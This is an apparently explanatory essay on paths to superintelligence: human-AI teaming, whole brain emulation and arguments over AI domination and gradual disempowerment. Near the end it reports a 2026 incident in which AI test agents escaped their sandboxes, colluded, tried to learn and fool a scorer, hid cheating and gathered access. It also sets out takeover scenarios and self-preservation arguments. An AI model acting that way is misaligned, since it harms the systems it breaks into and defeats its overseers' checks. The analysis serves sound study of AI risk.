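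In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as a single system that engineers could improve. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and measured how much it slowed writing. In 1968 his team demonstrated the computer mouse, linked documents and shared on-screen editing. He wanted the team to use its tools to design better ones, a form of recursive improvement that includes people.

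People have tested such partnerships longest in chess. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov attributed their success to a better method of working with the programs.

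Human partners clearly improved the play of the best chess programs for perhaps 10 or 15 years after a machine first beat the world champion. The programs then became so strong that a human partner who overruled one was usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. People can still choose the openings and decide which lines deserve more computing time, but that rarely changes the result.

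### Does the AI do better with people than alone?

Studies of human-AI teams often report only that people do better with AI than without it. That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to use AI, but it can't show whether the person contributes anything. The "human obsolescence" standard that Genewein and colleagues considered for ASI requires comparing the AI alone with the AI working with people.

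Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did about half a standard deviation better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone by about the same amount when the AI was better.

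These results are now mostly of historical interest. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and in most of them a person made a decision after seeing a program's suggestion. Only about a tenth of the results involved creating something, such as a text or an image, and combinations of people and AI tended to do better on those tasks. Today's systems can explain their answers, ask questions and carry out long projects, so people can work with them in ways those experiments did not test.

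People can make a stronger AI less accurate by overruling its correct answers. Suppose an AI answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a human partner reverses 10 of its answers. If the partner cannot tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers, about nine of the ten reversals will turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the team will score about 82. The partner raises the score only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong.

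Studies of language models in medicine have found similar results. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with conventional resources 74 per cent, but GPT-4 alone, with instructions written by the researchers, scored about 90 per cent. In a second trial, published in 2025, doctors decided how to treat patients. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Written cases leave out examining patients and earning their trust, so neither trial shows that doctors would add nothing to GPT-4 in a hospital.

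People still contribute more to long projects. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, as Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A large minority of the successes needed no help. The figure does not show how many tasks would have failed without intervention, which might be a crucial correction or a brief clarification.

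In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that in mid-2026 experienced researchers could still see faults that the agents had missed. So the answer to DeepMind's question currently depends on the task. People rarely improve on the best AI at chess and may add little to it on written medical cases, but they still contribute to research that takes hours or days.

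### Where the intelligence of a merged system lies

Neuralink has connected a brain implant to an AI agent, xAI's Grok. A man with ALS can think the words "Hey Neuralink" and describe a task, and Grok then takes over his computer and carries it out. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that the company has tested the prototype with only one person and has not published detailed figures on its accuracy or reliability. The prototype may greatly increase his independence. But a five-word instruction carries about 25 bits, and Grok has to work out everything else, just as it would if he typed the same words on a keyboard.

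Some philosophers would nevertheless count the AI as part of the user's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that if a man with memory loss always consults a notebook, the notebook is in effect part of his memory. Erler and Müller mention this view as a challenge to the distinction between enhancements and tools. If it is right, a person who constantly relied on a superintelligent AI might qualify as superintelligent.

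That would settle what belongs to the person, but not which part does the thinking. The man wrote the entries in his notebook and understands them. An AI far more intelligent than its user would reach conclusions the user could not have reached and might not understand. If it would reach the same conclusions with a different user or with none, the intelligence lies in the AI. The person contributes goals and preferences. These may matter more than anything else about the system, but they do not make it more intelligent.

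In that case, merger is not a separate route to superintelligence, because someone has to build a superintelligent AI before anyone can merge with it. Partnership could be a separate route only while people and AI together clearly outperform the AI alone. During that time, teams might make discoveries that neither could make alone, including ways to build better AI. Each improvement in the AI would make it harder for people to keep contributing.

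A brain with artificial cortex, as Kurzweil imagines it, could be different, because the intelligence would belong to the whole if neither the biological nor the artificial part could do the work alone. But the artificial part would often have to wait for the biological one. A nerve signal may need a hundredth of a second to cross the brain, and in that time a 2 GHz processor goes through 20 million cycles. Engineers who wanted more intelligence would have good reason to let the artificial part work without waiting. The more often this succeeded, the less the result would depend on the biological brain.

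## Copying a human brain into software

A whole brain emulation would have a particular person's memories and habits of thought but would run on a computer. Chalmers counts it as AI, while Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) suggest that it may be a radical new form of human enhancement. Their report, *Whole Brain Emulation*, is the technical plan that later work builds on. Nobody has yet emulated the whole brain of any animal.

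### Emulation and simulation

An emulation has to do more than behave like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom treat a brain as a system whose state, x, changes from moment to moment according to a rule, f, and whose output, O, depends on that state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model that gives the same outputs as the brain for the same sensory input I is a simulation. It is an emulation only if its internal rule also matches the brain's rule f, apart from how it labels the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it did not.

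Brain activity is noisy and probably chaotic, so small differences would soon make the copy behave differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that its behaviour stay within the range expected of the original.

### Scanning, reconstruction and simulation

To scan a brain with present methods, a laboratory preserves it chemically after death, cuts it into extremely thin slices and photographs them with an electron microscope. Software then reconstructs the brain by tracing each nerve fibre from slice to slice, finding the synapses and identifying the types of cell. It also has to estimate the model's settings, such as how strongly each synapse acts. A computer then runs the model with a simulated body and surroundings, which provide sensory input and respond to the brain's commands.

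Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a computer could emulate a human brain. From level 4 onward, each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What the software has to represent |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, as in classic AI, with no neurons |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and their connections |
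| 4 | Individual nerve impulses, firing properties and changing synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes are, and the internal shape of cells |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules |
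| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The levels in lower rows need more data and computing power, but less theory about what each part of the brain does. Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. They thought these levels would need images with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. At one byte per image point, images of a 1.2-litre brain would fill about a billion terabytes.

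Brain emulation depends on scale separation, the assumption that processes below some level of detail don't matter individually. A program that emulates an old games console can ignore the electrons in the console's circuits, because only the ones and zeros affect the game. Turbulent fluids have no such level. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has none either.

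They also argue that engineers would need little understanding of the brain as a whole. If the parts and the local rules were right, intelligence would emerge without anyone knowing why. A copy made to reach superintelligence might not even have to match a particular person. A "species generic" emulation, as they call it, would have the full human range of behaviour and learning ability, and people could educate it. But people who hope to live on in software would need a copy that kept most of their own memories and skills.

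### How far the maps have got

A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. Biologists published the first in 1986, for a roundworm with 302 neurons. The FlyWire Consortium finished one for an adult female fruit fly's brain in 2024. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a larger map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains in this much detail. The table's figures for mouse and human cortex come from Diario Las Américas' *Podremos copiar tu cerebro*, and the male fly's synapse count comes from Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026).

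| Tissue | Published | Cells | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | over 50 million |
| Human cortex, one cubic millimetre | 2024 | about 57,000 | 150 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, about one cubic millimetre | 2025 | over 200,000 | about 500 million |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 neurons | about 125 million |

The human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly 618,000 times as many as the female fly's. It also has 10^14 synapses, 2 million times the fly's 50 million.

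Reconstructing the male fly's neurons took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take almost 23 million years of labour. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the roundworm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

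Most of the cost of mapping a mammal's connectome, the network of connections between its neurons, would be paying people to correct the software's tracing errors. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging it would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human checking would add $7 billion to $21 billion. The total cost therefore depends mainly on how much of the checking AI can take over.

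Recording what neurons do is harder still. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see single impulses. The mouse map is valuable because the researchers had also recorded tens of thousands of neurons in the same tissue while the animal watched visual stimuli, and such paired data are very rare.

According to the website of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the bottleneck is data, not hardware or algorithms, and faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons is increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. A 2026 review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion about measuring human brains, according to *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* in The Brighter Side of News. Zhang's group expects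 models of living people's brains to combine detailed maps of small regions, statistical estimates for the rest and whole-brain scans. Such a model would fill in most synapses from averages, so it would probably lose any memories stored in particular synapses.

Researchers at Stanford plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the twin would be useful or feasible. A model trained this way might predict brain activity well without reproducing its causes.

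### Why wiring alone does not give behaviour

Modellers have to add a great deal to a wiring diagram before it does anything. In a fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, each neuron adds up its inputs while leaking charge, then fires and resets when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is:

strength = sign × number of synapses × constant

Only the number of synapses comes directly from the map. Another program predicts from the microscope images whether each connection excites the next neuron (a positive sign) or inhibits it (a negative sign). *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) explains that the model gives every neuron the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

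Two neurons with the same wiring can behave differently if their synapses differ in strength. Suppose a neuron receives signals through ten excitatory synapses and eight inhibitory ones. If all are equally strong, the net input is +2 and the neuron may fire. If each inhibitory synapse is one and a half times as strong as each excitatory one, the net input is −2 and the neuron does not fire. Synapses also change with learning, and hunger, arousal and hormones alter how a fly responds to the same smell. Electron microscope images contain little of this information.

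Wiring still accounts for some behaviour. When Shiu's group activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis to feed. The model also predicted which neurons in between should matter. The researchers tested these predictions by using light to activate those neurons in living flies, and only some proved correct.

### The virtual fly of 2026

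In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious. The team, which includes Shiu, connected his brain model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events such as touching sugar activate sensory neurons in the model. The software then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Eon chose some of these conversions by hand. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon calls the model's visual activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

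*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord turn such commands into movement, and the demonstration includes none of them. A short script that told the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would produce a similar video. The video therefore fails as evidence of an upload, though the model itself may still be sound. Running the same body with a randomly rewired brain would be a better test, since it would show how much the fly's wiring contributes. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the brain emulation group Carboncopies, also rejects the term "upload". Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but the reporter for the technology site The Verge could not work out what the figure measured.

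After the male fly map appeared in September, programmers used it to play *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* player had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

Crude copies of a brain could work better than critics expect, but they seem vulnerable to errors that affect every neuron in the same way. One reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that artificial neural networks survive pruning, rounding and added noise, and that brains evolved in noisier conditions. Another replied that independent errors tend to cancel out, but shared errors do not. For example, a tiny dose of LSD changes the whole mind. The reply seems right, and a model that assigns one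 constant to the entire brain risks a shared error.

### From a human emulation to a superintelligent one

A faithful emulation would start with human-level intelligence. Its operators could then run it faster, copy it or edit it, which could produce what Bostrom calls speed, collective and quality superintelligence respectively.

Running 50,000 emulated experts at ten times human speed might be enough to meet DeepMind's standard for ASI, which calls for roughly that scale. If emulating one brain at human speed takes 10^18 operations a second, this would need about as much computing power as 290,000 Frontier supercomputers. The true number could be far lower or higher, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect memory and the links between chips to be a tighter limit than processing power. Fifty copies each of a thousand specialists would probably make a better research institute than 50,000 copies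 of one specialist.

Editing an emulated brain might raise the quality of its thought. Engineers could enlarge one copy's working memory, compare it with an unedited copy and return to a backup if the change did harm. A trial might take days instead of a human generation. But engineers who can copy a brain without understanding it may not know which changes would improve it. Trial and error could help, but it might make many conscious minds suffer. Fast emulated neuroscientists might instead work out how their own brains function.

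### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

Bostrom predicted that work on emulation would produce neuromorphic AI before a working emulation, because an emulation has to get nearly every important part of a brain right, while an AI might need only a few principles, such as the rule by which the cortex learns. Whoever discovered such a rule could use it at once, long before anyone could scan a whole human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had already listed AI among the uses of partial results from emulation research. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that an AI based on only a few insights about brains might be very unlike a human.

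Sandberg and Bostrom claim that a brain could be emulated without anyone understanding how it works as a whole. If so, researchers could make great progress on emulation without discovering principles they could use in AI, which weakens the argument that emulation research would lead to brain-inspired AI. The outcome also depends on which technology comes last. If good models and computers already existed when scanning became possible, emulation could follow the first full scan so quickly that there would be little time to develop brain-inspired AI. If scans came first, researchers might spend years testing partial theories on them, which would make brain-inspired AI more likely. Current work on flies looks more like the second case.

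AI has also advanced much faster than brain mapping since Bostrom wrote. Language models use networks of simple units inspired by early neuroscience, but their developers did not need a connectome. Bostrom's argument still gives good reason to expect brain-inspired AI before a human emulation, but not to expect it before other kinds of advanced AI. Brain research might instead improve existing systems, for example by showing how to learn from less data. Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the male fly map, suggests in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* that the fly's architecture could inspire more efficient AI.

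### Whether the person survives

Scanning by slicing destroys the brain. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) also considers a gradual method, in which tiny devices each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it and then replace it. If every replacement is perfect, the person behaves normally throughout, even when no biological neurons remain.

Chalmers asks what would happen to a person's consciousness if devices gradually replaced their neurons. It could vanish when a device replaced one particular neuron, which seems arbitrary. It could fade while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed, which would make them deeply mistaken about their own experience. He finds it much more plausible that consciousness would remain, and infers that a complete upload would be conscious too. Someone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological can accept that it would fade, since perfect replacements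 would produce the same reports whether or not the person experienced anything.

Even if an upload were conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. Suppose a scan creates a digital Dave and leaves the original unharmed. Most people would say that the man is Dave and the software is a copy. It is hard to see why destroying the man would turn the copy into Dave. Some philosophers answer that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, so the copy would be Dave only if the original no longer existed. Gradual replacement supports a more hopeful view, because if a surgeon replaced 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month, it would be hard to name the month in which he died. Chalmers leans towards the view that a person would survive uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload.

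Enhancement requires the same person to exist before and after. If Dave survives, uploading him and then speeding him up is human enhancement, and the gradual method includes a stage of human-machine merger. If he does not survive, the engineers have used his brain as the design for a new digital mind, which is closer to building an AI. The software could be identical in both cases, so whether Dave survives does not affect how intelligent it could become.

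## Whether an AI that surpasses people would dominate them

The claim that a superintelligent AI would dominate people could mean that it would outperform them at every task, displace them from the economy and public institutions, or take control against their will. These outcomes need not occur together. Chess programs outperform every grandmaster, yet people still play in and watch human tournaments. Power looms displaced hand weavers but did not take control of them. An army can conquer a country whose people are cleverer than its soldiers.

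Good's and Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion supports the claim that AI will far outperform people, but it doesn't show what such an AI would try to do. To take over by force, the AI would also need goals that conflict with ours, a reason to seek power and the means to succeed. Bostrom argued for each of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), claiming that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

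### Intelligence without shared values

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, which can serve any end. A sufficiently intelligent being therefore need not be wise or kind, though people often assume it would be. A superintelligent AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating more digits of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

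Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would produce what Chalmers calls a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards David Hume's opposing view, that reason does not determine what anyone values, but he isn't certain. Bostrom thinks his own thesis could hold even if Kant was right, because an AI could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to grasp moral truths. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man who plans his life carefully but never cares about pain that will fall on a future Tuesday may be irrational without being unintelligent.

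The commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) stresses that the thesis is about which minds someone could build. The thesis provides little evidence about which minds are likely. It removes one reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind, but gives no reason to expect it to be hostile.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's goals could end up far from what its developers intended. Developers do not write goals into a modern AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. The book compares this to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food because it supplied energy. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste but supply almost no energy. An AI's goals would not have to be malicious to endanger people. Chalmers notes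 that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

This is a good argument that developers cannot be sure what they have built, but it doesn't justify being nearly certain of disaster. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect and test a model, retrain it and decline to release it. Today's models also learn from human writing, which is full of human values. Nobody knows how far those values would survive many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers points out that an AI might intend to pass its values on and still fail, for instance if a crisis forced it to build a successor in a hurry.

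### Power as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals competing for food, mates and status. They argued that AI did not evolve this way, so it would not seek dominance unless someone built in that drive.

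Bostrom can accept all of this. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would calculate no more digits if someone switched it off, fewer if someone gave it a different goal, and more if it had more computers. It would therefore have reasons to stay in operation, protect its goal and acquire resources, although it would not value survival or wealth as ends in themselves. Bostrom compares this to filling out a tax return. Nobody has a drive to do it, but most people do it because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

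His reply refutes the claim that an AI without an evolved drive would have no reason to seek power. But LeCun has a point that this reason could be weak for some goals. An AI asked to translate one document by five o'clock would gain little from more resources and would take a large risk by trying to seize them. Open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, are far more dangerous because more power always helps. Bostrom himself limits his claim to "a wide range" of goals and situations, and he describes cases in which an agent would willingly change its goals, for example to convince a trading partner that it will keep a promise.

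LeCun thinks engineers can give AI limited objectives with built-in safeguards. Chalmers likewise suggests starting with systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own, but he doubts people would stop there, since someone would eventually build autonomous systems. LeCun's point about evolution does not settle this disagreement, which is about engineering and whether people would refrain from building such systems.

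### Whether an AI could win

An AI that wanted control would still need the ability to take it. Bostrom's 2014 book uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead in capability large enough for its holder to take control of the world. He thought a fast transition to superintelligence would make such a lead much more likely. Suppose the best AI project is always six months ahead of the second-best. If capability doubles every year on some measure, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4, which could be harmless. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64, which could be decisive.

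However, an AI that surpasses people in capability would not necessarily have more power than they do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI as a separate species. They expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that the central disagreement is over whether more capable systems automatically become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power a system gets, so safety depends mainly on these factors. Genewein and colleagues accept that AGI may turn out to be a normal technology in this sense.

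Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a beginner who plays a top chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. But both sides in chess start with equal pieces, whereas an AI would start with no army, factories or legal rights. Even a beginner can beat a strong program that starts without most of its pieces.

People might give an AI the power it lacks, though. Chalmers concludes that a superintelligence kept in a sealed virtual world would get out if it wanted to, because it could learn enough about human psychology to persuade someone to release it, perhaps by offering to cure diseases. In a business, it might not need to persuade anyone. According to the EA Forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives defer to AI on most or all of their big decisions. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*,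 accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power differ, but their argument is reassuring only as long as institutions are careful about what they delegate.

Rival AI systems might also prevent any one of them from taking over. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share our values. If many systems relied on the same laws to deal with one another, a system that attacked people's property would undermine laws it needed itself. Chalmers answers that AI much more powerful than us would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. His worry has some historical support, since rival European powers kept one another in check from the 1880s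 and still divided most of Africa among themselves. Competition among AI systems makes a single ruler less likely, but people benefit only if at least some powerful systems continue to act in their interests.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers earn about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Companies therefore have to attract workers and please customers. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would shrink, and people would have less influence through what they buy and where they work.

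Competition would drive the change through choices that could each be sensible for the person making them. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. AI workers can be copied, while human experts take years to train, and employers pay social insurance and follow safety rules only for humans. Students might stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would make employers still more dependent on AI.

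Governments would also need people less. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have little financial reason to listen to its citizens, and political scientists have made a similar argument about states funded by oil. Citizens could try to protect their incomes by voting, but companies that gained from automation could spend part of their growing wealth on influencing voters and laws. Kulveit and colleagues think this interaction between wealth and politics makes the process hard to stop, because people would be losing economic, political and cultural influence at the same time.

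They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, if the economy grew tenfold while people's share of income fell from 60 to 12 per cent, people would be twice as rich but would control only a fifth of their former share of the economy. Many might not notice or mind the loss. In the absolute form, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could not afford necessities. That could end in human extinction even if no AI intended it.

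This argument implies that people as a whole could lose influence even if AI improved gradually and every system did exactly what its owner asked. Displacement could therefore lead to loss of control, though the two are distinct.

The weakest assumption in gradual scenarios may be that the process continues undisturbed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for combining steady human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment might instead cause political upheaval, new laws or a fall in demand that cut off investment in AI. If people kept their shares in AI companies and continued to direct them, power would also stay with human owners. That might be very bad for everyone else, but it would be domination by people rather than by AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that owners would struggle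 to oversee work that was too fast and complex for them to follow. This is plausible, but nobody can yet say how much control owners would lose.

### What the 2026 incidents reveal about motives

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems left their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. The case is the best evidence so far on whether capable AI seeks power without instructions, but it involved present models, not a superintelligence.

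Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR and the safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal answers, which early reports had assumed was the goal. They had already found a way to get correct answers by cheating but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

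The agents thus seem to have wanted a good score. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to hide their cheating from the scorer. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Investigators found no evidence that the agents wanted to rule anyone.

That is only partly reassuring, because Bostrom's argument does not require such a wish. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and other things that might help the group. This looks like a small case of instrumental convergence, in which an ordinary goal led agents to seek broadly useful power. It also counts against the idea that AI without an evolved drive would stay within its authority.

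Training and test design explain part of the behaviour. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded some of the same kinds of cheating. A model with more chances to stop and report failure might have behaved differently.

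Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks talk of rogue machines is a distraction. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident, and that attributing autonomy or intent to the models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility. She may well be right about prevention, but better isolation would not explain why the agents tried to get out, and a system does not need humanlike intentions to cause the damage Bostrom describes.

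Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Writing in a personal capacity, she says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She imagines agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bringing later models into it and gradually gaining control of AI development. 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, also sees the recent incidents as support for arguments about loss of control that used to be theoretical. Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, and a full takeover would still require AI to have a lasting aim of control and the ability to defeat human resistance, both of which sceptics doubt.

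The agents' cooperation weakens the hope that AI systems would restrain one another. Cotra reports that many helped their peers even when it didn't benefit their own tasks, and that some risked failing their tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals others suggested without consistently questioning them. But the group did not act as one coherent mind, since agents sometimes interfered with each other's work and at least one refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Most of the agents were also copies of a single model, so the incident is poor evidence about how systems from rival companies would treat each other.

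The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, studied mainly one week of activity and could not question the model responsible for most of it. Commenters on LessWrong discussing the report objected that the investigators had to analyse the records using OpenAI models, including one that had taken part in the attack. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced the agent. METR itself thinks the underlying motives, and how training produced them, need further investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

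### Enhanced people as rulers

Chalmers sees advantages in reaching superhuman intelligence by enhancing humans or emulating their brains. The resulting minds would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from, and we understand the faults in human values well. Bostrom agrees that an emulation might inherit its original's motives, but warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

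But if the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, as LeCun argues, enhanced people would have it and AI might not. Enhanced people would also have sympathy, loyalty and unenhanced families, but these have not stopped people from conquering and enslaving one another, and enhancement would make a would-be tyrant more capable.

How much power enhanced people could gain depends on the route. Selected or edited children would take decades to grow up, and they would still need sleep, money and allies. Other people would have time to respond, for example by widening access or passing laws. The more likely danger is that enhanced families would gradually displace others from the best positions and pass their advantages on. Emulations could be much more dangerous because an operator could copy one ambitious person thousands of times and make every copy think faster than any opponent.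 Chalmers adds that emulations, wanting to preserve themselves, might place more value on emulations than biological people do.

A superintelligence that began as a human would have a narrower range of possible goals, which is an advantage over an AI whose goals nobody knows. But its human origin would give much less protection against the ordinary human reasons for seeking power.

### Four possible futures and the promise of merger

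Chalmers thinks people in a world with superhuman AI would face extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. Under isolation, people and AI would have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lived in a virtual world. Under inferiority, they would share a world as unequal partners, with people the lesser. Under integration, people would become superintelligent themselves. The table relates these futures to the different senses of domination.

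| Future | Would AI outperform people? | Would it displace them? | Would it control them against their will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, though extinction could also follow from gradual displacement |
| Isolation | Yes | Not within their own world | Only if AI imposed the separation |
| Inferiority | Yes | Probably | Not if people accepted the arrangement and could leave it |
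| Integration | Not those who kept up | Probably those who did not | Possibly, and enhanced people might do the controlling |

Chalmers prefers integration to isolation or inferiority. Isolation would cut people off from progress, and inferiority might make their lives seem much less significant, even if the AI valued human happiness above everything else. Musk and Altman also recommend merging with AI, so that people will not have to compete with it.

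Merger would have to come early enough to offer this protection. If superintelligent AI came first, people could merge with it only if it allowed them to, and an AI willing to do that would already be fairly safe. Chalmers himself suggests that designers might make AI value our enhancement. In that case the AI's values would protect people, and merger would be one of the benefits.

If merger came first, it would protect people only as long as the human part stayed in charge. Present implants give no reason to expect this, because the connected AI does nearly all the work. Competition would also put merged people under the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe in companies. Someone who let the artificial part decide would act faster than someone who checked each decision, so the biological part could lose influence. Chalmers accepts that people who wanted to match the speed and capacity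 of machines would probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Anyone who doubts that a person survives uploading would regard giving this up as a form of extinction.

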